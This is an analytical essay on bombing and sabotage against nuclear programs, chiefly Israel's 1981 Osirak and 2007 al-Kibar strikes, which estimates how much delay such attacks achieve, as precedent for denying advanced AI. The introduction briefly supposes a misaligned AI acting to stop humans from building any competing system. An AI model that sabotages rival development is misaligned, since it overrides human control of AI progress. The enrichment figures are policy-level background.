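# Strikes and Sabotage Against Nuclear Programs as Precedents for Denying an Adversary AI

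## How a nuclear weapons program can be slowed, and how delay is measured

States have bombed reactors, sabotaged enrichment plants and killed scientists to keep other states from building nuclear weapons. Governments call this counterproliferation, a term for any action, including force, to stop or slow another state's acquisition of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks between 1941 and the early 2010s on nuclear facilities or materials in countries that did not have the bomb. In the earliest, in 1942, British commandos tried and failed to sabotage a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway. The Allies believed heavy water was the main bottleneck of the German nuclear project. Allied bombers hit the same plant in November 1943 and set its production back by a few months, and in 1944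 saboteurs sank the ferry on which Germany was trying to move heavy water out of Norway.

When attackers used force to deny a state the bomb, did they delay the effort or end it? What does that imply for attempts to use force, export controls, inspection or agreement to keep an adversary from having advanced AI? A rival state might strike data centers or sabotage AI training because it fears what another state would do with the result. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might try to stop people from building any system that could compete with it. Nuclear programs are the closest precedent for both, though a computing cluster is a rather different target from a reactor.

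### What a bomb program needs

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), whose atoms can split in a self-sustaining chain reaction. It also needs a design and people who can turn it into working parts. The material is usually the hardest of these to obtain. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models how an attacker could best delay such a project. It assumes that the basics of weapon design are public, but that a state cannot buy weapons-grade material on the open market and so has to build the industry that makes it.

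One way to get the material is to make plutonium in a reactor. Most natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, but in a reactor some of its atoms absorb a neutron and turn into plutonium-239 over hours and days. The operators then remove the spent fuel and chemically separate the plutonium in a reprocessing plant. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), describes reprocessing as more demanding and dangerous than enriching uranium, and harder to hide and protect. A state that has just started on this route may depend on a single reactor, which is large and cannot be moved. Such a reactor is a choke point, meaning a facility, material or supplier that the program cannot continue without and cannot easily replace. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq and Syria each had one main choke point when Israel bombed them.

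The other route makes bomb material out of uranium itself. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element with a different number of neutrons) that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Uranium Enrichment* describes the steps. Mills crush the ore and extract a concentrate called yellowcake. A conversion plant purifies it and combines it with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, which enrichment plants handle as a gas. Uranium's isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so a gas centrifuge separates them by weight. Its rotor spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, which pushes the slightly heavier molecules outward and leaves the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge achieves very little, operators link hundreds or thousands of them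 and pass the richer gas from each to the next.

Natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and weapons-grade usually means 90 percent or more, because purer uranium allows a smaller, lighter bomb. Most of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapons-grade comes at the start. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. The number of units needed depends on how rich in uranium-235 the feed, product and waste are, regardless of the type of machine used. By Holdren's figures, producing one kilogram at 93 percent takes 202 units starting from natural uranium, 58 from reactor fuel at 5 percent, and about 5 from uranium at 60 percent.

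| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium needed at this level to make 1 kg at 93% | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 232 kg | none |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 19.7 kg | 71% |
| 60% | 1.55 kg | 97% |
| 93% | 1 kg | 100% |

The middle column explains the right-hand one. The centrifuges start with a large mass of material, nearly all of it unwanted, and by 60 percent enrichment hardly any of that mass is left. NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) makes the same point by counting atoms. Natural uranium contains 993 unwanted atoms for every 7 of uranium-235. The number of unwanted atoms falls to 133 at 5 percent enrichment, 28 at 20 percent, and 1 at 90 percent. By that count, between 4 and 5 remain at 60 percent.

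A stockpile can therefore matter more to an attacker than the plant that produced it. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which had taken some 55,000 separative work units to make. Holdren calculates that another 1,500 units would turn it into enough 93 percent uranium for 11 to 14 weapons. One percent of Iran's former centrifuges could supply that in roughly nine to eighteen months. An attacker who wrecks the other 99 percent but misses the stockpile has mostly destroyed machines the target no longer needs for its first bombs.

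News reports often express this closeness as breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. Breakout time depends heavily on the starting material. According to NTI, a plant with nearly 6,000 early-generation centrifuges could make about 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in a year from natural uranium, and about 180 kilograms from uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent. Breakout time doesn't include designing, fabricating and testing the weapon, or developing the means to deliver it. Holdren reports respectable estimates of a month to a year for fabrication alone, once the state has the material.

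How long that stage takes depends on the bomb's design and the people building it. A gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, is simple but needs around 50 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent. An implosion bomb, which squeezes its charge with explosives, needs only 20 to 25 kilograms but is much harder to engineer. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that by 1991, after years of well-funded work, Iraqi scientists had still not fully solved the shaped explosives for implosion, the device that supplies the first neutrons, or the conversion of enriched uranium into bomb components. Some of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn slowly through practice and which documents do not fully convey. Air strikes on buildings do not remove it. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*,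 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes this point about Iran, which lost many leading scientists and officials but could replace them over time.

### Preventive strikes, and the difference between delaying and ending

A preemptive strike answers an attack that the striker believes is imminent, while a preventive strike hits a capability that may become dangerous later. Nearly all strikes on nuclear programs have been preventive, because a half-built reactor poses no imminent threat, and an international norm weighs against preventive force. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007 and found that the strikes that delayed a program came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, when they also had the weakest standing in international law. A government that waits for a good legal case may find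 that destroying any single building would no longer delay the program much.

A nuclear program ends only when the state permanently loses the ability to build a bomb or no longer wants one, and anything short of that is a delay. Bombing directly affects only the ability. It may also change what the state's leaders want, but they could decide either that the program is not worth continuing or that they need a deterrent more than ever. A hedging state develops the ability to make a bomb without deciding to make one, so it may have no settled wish for a bomb that an attack could change, and the attack could provoke it into deciding to build one.

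It is easy to confuse delaying a program with ending it. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* asks whether the June 2025 strikes delayed Iran's program "by months" or dismantled it "for years", but a program that resumes after some years has also only been delayed. Delay can still be very valuable, because something else may end the program in the meantime, such as the fall of the government, or a war or agreement that brings in inspectors. The attack then deserves part of the credit. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), argues that strikes may backfire in the long run unless somebody also addresses the security fears that made the target want the bomb.

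### Net delay

The time a strike gains is the date on which the program would have succeeded after the attack, minus the date on which it would have succeeded without one. This is the net delay. It is often much shorter than the time the target needs to replace what it lost, and a simple formula shows why:

net delay = rebuild time − slack − time gained through greater effort

Slack is the time that would have passed before the program needed the destroyed item. If a state loses a plant that it would not have used for two years, the first two years of rebuilding do not delay its program. Brown and colleagues borrow the idea from ordinary project management. In one of their examples, a task has two weeks of slack, so an attack that sets it back six weeks delays the whole project by four. A task with slack can still be a better target than one without. In the same example, attacking any of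 the tasks without slack delays the project by only two weeks, because the damage is quicker to repair.

The target sees the attack and changes its plans. It can increase its effort by putting more money and staff on the remaining tasks, up to the point where extra resources no longer help, or it can switch to a different enrichment technology. In Brown and colleagues' model, the attacker picks the strikes that cause the longest delay, assuming the target will then respond as well as it can.

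Suppose a state is ten years from its first bomb when an attacker destroys a plant that would take five years to rebuild. The program would not have needed the plant for another two years, so the work that depends on it starts three years late and the bomb moves from year 10 to year 13. The alarmed government then triples the budget and runs tasks in parallel that it had planned to do one after another, which saves two years. The bomb arrives in year 11, a net delay of one year, so an official who announces a five-year setback has overstated the delay fivefold.

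If the extra effort saves four years instead of two, the bomb arrives in year 9, a year earlier than it would have without the attack, and the net delay is minus one year. This is most likely when the program was drifting before the attack, because a government that was undecided and spending little has a lot of room to speed up. Braut-Hegghammer thought in 2011 that Iran was in this position, able to produce fissile material but without agreement among its elite to go ahead, and warned that an attack could hasten an Iranian bomb.

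The last term can also favor the attacker. Leaders who fear a second raid may put less into the program, extending the delay, and if they give it up the delay is permanent. Braut-Hegghammer considers this more plausible for states at an early stage, which have invested little and may struggle to find anyone willing to sell them sensitive equipment again. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, add that a strike can scare off foreign suppliers, which lengthens the rebuild time for a state that depends on them. A country with its own engineers rebuilds sooner. Similar strikes on similar facilities could therefore cause delays ranging from very little to many years, depending on the state.

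### Why nobody can observe the date without the attack

Net delay is the difference between the date a target finishes a nuclear weapon after an attack and the date it would have finished one without the attack. The date without the attack can never be observed, and if the target never finishes a weapon, neither date can be. An analyst has to estimate what would have happened without the attack by judging whether the machinery would have worked, whether inspectors would have caught the diversion of material, whether suppliers would have kept delivering, and whether the leaders would have gone through with building a weapon. Reasonable people can differ by years on each of these.

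Official estimates of the delay are inconclusive, partly because they measure different things. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* collects several from the weeks after June 2025. The Pentagon put the setback at one to two years and Israel's Atomic Energy Commission put it at "many years", while Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, said Iran would need years to rebuild three sites. Gabbard's estimate covers only rebuilding time, and it is unclear whether the other two allow for slack or for greater Iranian effort.

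Even rebuilding is hard to track from outside. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its director told the UN Security Council in late October 2026 that the agency had seen no repair or reconstruction at Iran's bombed sites since June 2025, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. But in mid-November its inspectors still could not verify the location or condition of the highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The lack of visible repairs could mean that the government has given up, is waiting, or is working somewhere else.

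Comparing many cases helps only a little in measuring delay. Kreps and Fuhrmann conclude that peacetime strikes delayed programs modestly, and that wartime strikes did worse because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. This is probably the best general estimate available, but they count only two peacetime strikes by 2012, both Israeli, so the finding depends heavily on how one interprets each. Analysts still dispute the effect of the older one, the 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Estimates range from the 15-year delay suggested by former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak to Reiter's view that the raid gained little time and may even have sped Iraq up.

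## Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor in Iraq

Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it went to war with a US-led coalition in January 1991. Analysts disagree about what Iraq would have done with the reactor if Israel had not bombed it.

### What France sold Iraq, and under what controls

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept IAEA safeguards. According to Reiter, Iraq nevertheless began considering a bomb in 1971 because it feared that Israel had one. In late 1974 it opened talks with France about a gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused to supply that model but agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor of its Osiris type, which became known as Osirak, and a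 much smaller reactor. That September Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, announced that the purchase was the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

Osirak was a poor first step toward a plutonium bomb. Engineers use reactors of its kind to test how materials stand up to radiation. Its fuel was uranium enriched to 93 percent, which contains very little of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium. To make much plutonium, Iraq would have had to put extra uranium into the core or wrap a blanket of it around the outside. Estimates of the plutonium yield vary widely. The last column below shows how long it would take to collect 5 kilograms of plutonium, which according to Reiter is enough only for the most sophisticated bomb designs.

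| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to collect 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA (1983), no blanket | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists (1979) | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| CIA (1983), with a blanket | 10 kg | 6 months |

The US Congressional Research Service had a still lower view of the reactor's potential. Shortly after the raid, it estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, even if it had evaded every inspection. The estimates vary partly because a uranium blanket around the core would raise plutonium output tenfold, as the CIA's two figures show. But the CIA strongly believed that Iraq would have had trouble building a blanket without the French or the IAEA noticing.

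Many people would have been in a position to notice if Iraq had misused the reactor. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, describes the terms of the sale in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Iraq accepted regular IAEA inspections, automatic cameras around the core, seals on the fuel rods and French management of the reactor through 1989. France promised to withhold new fuel if it found evidence of misuse. According to Reiter, diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms, in and out of the reactor pool. Some of these controls were not yet in place in June 1981. The reactor wasn't running, and the IAEA and Iraq had not drawn up the detailed inspection arrangements that would probably have covered the cameras.

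Iraq could also have tried to divert the reactor's fuel to a bomb, since the uranium was enriched to 93 percent, which is weapons-grade. To reduce this risk, France tried in the late 1970s to switch Iraq to a new fuel called Caramel, enriched to only 7 percent. Iraq refused, and because Caramel was not yet on the market, France gave way. In 1980 it shipped about 12 kilograms of the original fuel, roughly half of what an implosion bomb needs.

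France had taken a further precaution, which it hid from Iraq. Daragahi (2021), in *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam’s nuclear ambitions*, describes a US cable about a meeting in Paris on 25 July 1980, at which a senior French official swore American diplomats to secrecy and told them that France was irradiating the enriched uranium before sending it. Irradiated fuel is dangerously radioactive to handle, and anyone who wants the uranium has to separate it chemically from the waste. The official considered the irradiated fuel unusable for weapons.

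### The attempts to stop the reactor before 1981

Israel began by asking France to cancel the sale, and when that failed it leaked warnings about the reactor to the press. Then it turned to sabotage. On 6 April 1979 explosions hit a warehouse in La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French Mediterranean coast, where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. The bombs only damaged the core, and France went ahead with the delivery. Ramberg thinks destroying the core would have delayed the start of operations by years. Bombs also went off at the offices of French and Italian companies supplying laboratory equipment, but the exports continued.

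In June 1980 someone in Paris killed Yahya el-Meshad, an Egyptian nuclear engineer working for Iraq. Two Iraqi engineers on the project also died. Ramberg attributes the killings to Israel, as most accounts do, though Reiter says only that Israeli agents may have been responsible. The project continued, and Saddam may have harmed it more than the killings did by jailing two of his senior scientists. He arrested Hussain al-Shahristani in 1979 over alleged links to a banned party, and then the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had complained about the arrest.

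Iran attacked next, sending Phantom jets to bomb the nuclear center at Tuwaitha, where the reactor stood, at dawn on 30 September 1980, eight days into the Iran-Iraq War. The National Security Archive's *Document Friday* (2012) reproduces a CIA report from the following day that the bombs had hit only secondary buildings. The raid still interrupted the work, because most of the roughly 400 French staff left the country. Iraq also used the raid to keep IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying the site was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed, however, and the inspectors accounted for all the fuel when they returned.

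### The raid of 7 June 1981

By the fall of 1980 Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, wanted to bomb the reactor before it started up, because an attack on a running reactor could release radioactive material. He put the plan to his security cabinet on 14 October. His deputy prime minister and his chief of military intelligence were among those who objected. They doubted that Iraq could build a bomb and expected serious political damage, but the cabinet approved the plan.

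Eight F-16s dropped 16 bombs in less than two minutes and wrecked the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, and the United States held back a delivery of F-16s for a few months. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* shows that the Reagan administration should have expected the strike. The US ambassador had warned Washington repeatedly in 1980 that Israel would attack, but his reports never reached the new president's team, or the team ignored them.

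The raid left the French uranium intact. It remained in Iraq under IAEA supervision, and nine years later Iraq tried to make a bomb out of it.

### The covert program, 1981 to January 1991

Iraq said it would rebuild Osirak, and Saudi Arabia offered to help pay. France insisted on Caramel fuel for any new reactor and had shelved the project by 1984. Iraq stayed in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was destroyed while it pursued a secret weapons program. Saddam released Jafar from prison and told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel and must build it in secret. Jafar returned to work in September 1981 and eventually ran the program.

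Reiter writes that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. He cites Jafar's memoir and a 2003 television interview with Khidhir Hamza, another former Iraqi nuclear scientist, for all four numbers. Hamza is a weak source. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who defected, called him a professional liar, and David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with him, concluded that he had started to exaggerate. The numbers also imply that staff grew about 17-fold and money 25-fold, but Reiter elsewhere says both grew about 15-fold. The Israeli military analyst Yiftah Shapir also mentions thousands of new technicians in +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*, so the growth in staff is probably about right. The $10 billion is much less certain, especially since Iraq was paying for a war with Iran for most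 of the 1980s.

The scientists chose uranium for the new program and pursued several ways of enriching it at once. They spent heavily on electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter ones curve more sharply. A Yugoslav company or agency built them a plant for this. Later they concentrated on gas centrifuges, using West German technology. Their uranium came from Iraqi mines and from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. Soviet intelligence officers taught them to disguise their buildings and hide the heat from them. Fields (2025), in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, describes the work as fitful until 1987, with scientific and organizational problems.

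When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more, and plans for 1,000. Jafar estimated that the 1,000 would be ready in 1993 or 1994, by which time Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year from 1997. Shapir thinks Iraq would have had a nuclear capability by 1994, and Fields puts the date in the mid-to-late 1990s.

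After the invasion Iraq also tried a faster route to a bomb. It planned to use some 50 centrifuges to enrich its roughly 14 kilograms of 80 percent enriched uranium to 93 percent, and to combine this with the French fuel. At best this would have yielded about 24 kilograms, just enough for one implosion bomb. The French irradiation evidently did not deter Iraq from using the fuel, perhaps because much of the radioactivity had decayed in ten years. Some UN inspectors thought that Iraq could have assembled a device this way by the middle of 1991. Reiter doubts it, because when the coalition began bombing in January 1991, Iraq had not yet built the centrifuges, mastered the production of uranium hexafluoride or finished designing the bomb.

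### How much time the raid gained

If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, its covert program might have produced a bomb in 1995, which is near the middle of the estimates above. Iraq would then have taken 14 years after the raid to replace Osirak with another source of bomb material and finish a weapon. Those 14 years already include any time Iraq saved by working harder, so in the net-delay formula they equal rebuild time minus the time gained through greater effort. The net delay is therefore 14 years minus the slack, the years Iraq would have waited for a bomb even without the raid.

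| Iraq's first bomb without the raid | Slack | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 4 years | 10 years |
| 1990 | 9 years | 5 years |
| 1995 | 14 years | none |
| 1998 | 17 years | minus 3 years |

Israel claimed that the raid had set Iraq back by at least a decade, which is true only if Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb by 1985. Saddam hoped to have one by the mid-1980s, but Ramberg calls that hope either misinformed or delusional. During the Kuwait crisis, the Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial* cited Israeli specialists who were convinced that Osirak would by then have produced enough plutonium for nuclear weapons. That corresponds to the second row and a delay of about five years. Ehud Barak's estimate of a 15-year delay would mean that Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb in 1980, before the raid. His estimate makes sense only if he was also counting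 the delay from the 1991 war and the inspections after it.

The first two rows depend on the assumption that Iraq could have taken plutonium from Osirak without anyone stopping it. Defenders of the raid point to weaknesses in the inspections. Iraq had already shut the inspectors out once, and in January 1981 it imposed a wartime blackout that would have made cameras useless. Visits every two weeks would have left Iraq time to move material between them. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, told Congress that the inspections were inadequate, though the agency replied that he had never inspected Iraq.

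Reiter answers that the inspectors were only part of the protection. French technicians were at the reactor every day, and making plutonium would have used up fuel faster than normal research did. Even if nobody had seen the extra uranium going in, France would have wondered why Iraq needed so much fuel. He expects France would then have cut off the supply, stopping the reactor.

This depends on whether France would have given up a valuable customer. It had backed down once before, over Caramel. But it had refused to sell Iraq the reactor better suited to making plutonium, and the 1980 cable shows that it took precautions in secret, so they could not have been for show. Given this, I see little reason to think France would have kept supplying fuel after catching Iraq cheating.

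The American documents give more cause for concern about Italy, which was selling Iraq laboratories that could help it separate plutonium. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints the National Security Archive's introduction to the documents, reports that by the end of 1980 US intelligence believed that Iraq might have received some plutonium from Italy, and that Washington had difficulty getting answers from Rome. But Daragahi notes that US officials found no evidence of the secret bunker that Israel said lay beneath Osirak. The released files contain no intelligence assessments from 1980 and 1981 of Iraq's intentions, so they cannot establish what Saddam was planning.

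Iraq would also have needed a working design to build a bomb, and it had not finished one by 1991, even with thousands of people on the program. Hamza has said that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990 without the raid, but Reiter points out that this would have required a far smaller team to solve the same problems sooner.

Defenders of the raid have a better argument, which does not depend on Iraq cheating at Osirak. The raid ended French supply, and Iraq never again came close to having plutonium. In 1985 Iraq began planning a secret reactor of its own, Project 182, but it never got beyond theoretical studies and dropped the project in 1988. Jeremy Tamsett, whose 2004 article Reiter considers the best defense of the raid, argues that the switch to enrichment created supply, scientific and engineering problems that Iraq could not solve in time. The State Department's intelligence branch partly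 anticipated this in an assessment of 17 August 1981, quoted by Daragahi. It wrote that the bombing had temporarily set Iraq back by limiting its access to material and technical help, but that the raid might also have heightened Iraq's interest in a nuclear weapon.

Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) finds in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. In her policy brief for International Security, she writes that Iraq meant to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later obtained a larger reactor free of safeguards, not to make plutonium for bombs there. Destroying Osirak therefore deprived Iraq of a place to train and of the prospect of moving on to a plutonium reactor.

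Whether the raid delayed Iraq's bomb, and by how much, depends on when Iraq would otherwise have begun a serious effort to build one. Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Jafar and other scientists, describes the effort before the raid as drifting, "directionless and disorganized". If the drift had lasted until 1985, and Iraq had then needed eight years to build a plutonium reactor and a bomb, the bomb would have arrived in 1993, and the raid would have delayed it by two years. If the drift had lasted until 1990, the bomb would have arrived in 1998, and the raid would have brought it forward by three years. The eight years are only an illustration, but they show how the raid could have forced Iraq onto a slower route and still hastened the bomb.

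Reiter argues more directly that the raid did not delay an Iraqi bomb and may have hastened it. If Osirak could never have supplied a bomb, losing it did not set back the weapons program, and Iraq would have needed a secret program anyway. He thinks Iraq would probably have started one later without the raid. At the same pace of work, each year by which the raid moved up the start would have brought the bomb a year closer.

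The disagreement depends on two assumptions: whether Iraq could have got plutonium out of Osirak, and how soon Saddam would have organized a serious weapons program without the raid. The evidence on the first is fairly strong and goes against the strike's defenders. The evidence on the second is weaker. *Osirak Revisited* (Lewis 2005) reports that Iraqi scientists unanimously date the secret enrichment effort to the days after the raid. They had some reason to say so, since that timing makes their program look like a response to an attack. Saddam had been telling aides since 1978 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons, and the war with Iran gave him another motive, so he might have organized the program in the early 1980s anyway. The strike probably slowed or sped up Iraq's program by no more than a few years, and a ten-year delay is very unlikely.

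Even a short delay would have mattered a great deal if it had kept Iraq from having a bomb in January 1991. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, credits the raid with doing so. But his argument depends on Iraq having been on course for a bomb by 1990, which the reactor's limits and the unfinished design make doubtful. The raid had also led Iraq to hide the program from inspectors. When the coalition bombed Iraq, it missed sites it did not know about, and after the war inspectors had to find and dismantle what was left.

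## Israel's 2007 strike on the al-Kibar reactor in Syria

Israeli aircraft destroyed Syria's al-Kibar reactor on 6 September 2007. Syria, a member of the NPT, had hidden the reactor from the start, and Israel identified it only months before it was due to run. Iraq, also a member, had declared the reactor that Israel bombed there, and it began a secret weapons program after that strike. Syria never built another reactor, and the al-Kibar strike is more likely than any other to have ended a nuclear program.

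### The reactor and its late discovery

The reactor stood at al-Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (EEAS, 2026), delivered to the IAEA's board, describes it as gas-cooled, graphite-moderated and similar to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Graphite slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so a reactor of this type can run on natural uranium. Syria therefore didn't need enriched uranium from a foreign supplier who might cut it off. Plutonium also builds up in the natural uranium fuel itself, without the extra blanket of uranium that Osirak would have needed.

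Syria needed a foreign supplier for the reactor. In Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026), a former director at the Syrian state's Scientific Studies and Research Centre said that North Korea provided most of the expertise, design and technical help. Syria provided the site, security and infrastructure. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman writes that Syria bought the reactor with Iranian money and had been building it since the early 2000s. He adds that Israeli and American intelligence disagreed over whether Iran knew what it was paying for. Neither the IAEA nor the US government has established that Iran took part.

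Mohammed Suleiman, a brigadier general close to President Bashar al-Assad, ran the project outside the normal military hierarchy. He assumed that Israel could intercept electronic messages, so motorcycle couriers carried his plans on paper in sealed envelopes. Technicians knew only their own tasks, and Suleiman kept the project secret even from senior officers. The precautions worked for years. Amos Yadlin, then head of Israeli military intelligence, says that in 2006 Israel knew perhaps "5 or 6 out of 100" of what there was to know. American officials had long suspected that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on something nuclear, but they did not know what the building in the desert was.

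In early March 2007 Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, went to Vienna for a meeting of the IAEA's board. According to the American analyst David Makovsky, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered his lodgings and copied the contents of his computer in less than an hour. They found photographs taken inside the reactor building. In another account, from Israel, agents copied a Syrian official's laptop in a London hotel that July, so the details are uncertain. But the decisive evidence seems to have come from careless officials abroad, and if they had been more careful, Israel might not have identified the reactor before it began operating.

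Israeli military intelligence estimated that the reactor would go into operation in about two months. As at Osirak, Israel wanted to strike before then.

### Bush's refusal and the deniable strike

Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), Bush writes that American intelligence agencies were confident the building was a reactor but could not confirm that it was part of a weapons program, because they had not found the other plants such a program needs. His invasion of Iraq four years earlier, over weapons that turned out not to exist, probably made him want firmer evidence. He proposed instead to expose the reactor and press Syria diplomatically to give it up.

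Bush was right about the gap in the evidence, and inspectors have still not reported a working plant for separating plutonium. But waiting for evidence of one would have meant letting the reactor start. Olmert doubted that diplomacy would be enough, and Syria's later conduct suggests he was right, since it obstructed the IAEA for years even after the reactor was destroyed. Syria might have been more forthcoming in 2007 under an American threat to bomb the reactor, but with the reactor still standing, it would also have had more to gain by stalling.

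Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, feared that a strike would start a war. Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, thought Assad would not retaliate if Israel did not publicize it. After the raid, Olmert sent Assad a message through Turkey's prime minister, saying that Israel would not tolerate another reactor, planned no further attack, and would keep quiet if Assad did. Israel barred its newspapers from doing their own reporting on the raid and did not admit to it until March 2018. Assad said the planes had hit an empty, unfinished military building.

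Once Assad had denied that there was a reactor, he had much less public reason to retaliate. Syria did not strike back, and by the following summer it was negotiating with Israel through Turkey. Public silence about the strike probably helped, but it may not have been essential, since Iraq did not retaliate in 1981 either, after a raid that Israel openly claimed. Neither country was in a good position to fight Israel. The denial also meant that Syria could not openly replace the reactor, because it had said there never was one.

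### The evidence that it was a reactor

On 24 April 2008 US officials ended their silence about the strike with a public briefing. They showed photographs from inside the building and said it held a Yongbyon-type reactor, built with North Korean help, that was close to operating. They said the reactor was not set up to generate electricity and was poorly suited to research. The claim needed an independent check because the Bush administration had been wrong about Iraq, but Syria had made that difficult by leveling the site. According to *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026), IAEA director general Rafael Grossi also thinks it "very possible" that the Syrians set off explosions there to hinder an investigation.

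Syria allowed a single inspection, in 2008, and the inspectors' samples contained particles of processed uranium. Othman claimed the particles came from Israeli munitions, but the IAEA found that their chemical composition did not fit his explanation. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Its board then declared Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

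The investigation stalled until 2024, when Assad's government, in its last year, let inspectors take samples at three locations that the IAEA thought were connected with the reactor. The Arms Control Association (2025) reports that samples from one location contained many particles of natural uranium, some consistent with converting ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in making reactor fuel. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked to Site Bombed by Israel* notes that the government that replaced Assad had no explanation for the particles, and that the IAEA drew no conclusion about them in its 2025 report.

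The evidence became much stronger in 2026. On 17 July, Syria's new government told the IAEA about a site that Assad had never declared. Inspectors who went there in August had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium, according to *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026). They verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of finished fuel rods, rather than the yellowcake US officials had told reporters to expect. At al-Kibar, excavators uncovered cooling structures of the kind a reactor needs.

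The confidential IAEA report that followed on 1 September confirmed that Israel had bombed a reactor under construction and that Syria had made the fuel on its own territory (Murphy 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Grossi later called the reactor "almost completed". On 9 September the IAEA's board closed the case without objection. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy 2026) still gives the agency's finding as "very likely" a reactor, but the matching fuel and the cooling structures leave little doubt that it was one.

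The reactor's purpose is a little less certain. Grossi said that reactors of this type are very efficient at producing material for weapons, but he also said that intentions "cannot be judged". A peaceful purpose is hard to reconcile with a secret reactor that could not supply electricity. However, nobody has shown that Syria could have separated the plutonium from the spent fuel and made a bomb with it.

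| Part of the program | What Israel and the US knew in September 2007 | What inspectors had reported by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Photographs from inside, site located | Almost completed, never run |
| Fuel plant | Not located | Syria had one and never declared it |
| Fuel | Amount and location unknown | 55 tonnes of rods, 18 tonnes of scrap and waste |
| Plant for separating plutonium | Not located | None, but one site was meant for "planned reprocessing activities" |
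| Separated plutonium | None known | None |
| Weapon design and assembly | None known | None |

For nineteen years, the missing fuel plant was a good reason to doubt that Syria had a complete program. That reason is gone, but doubt remains about plutonium separation. The IAEA's report, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), mentions planned reprocessing at one of the three locations connected with the reactor, but "planned" could mean anything from a sketch to a half-equipped building.

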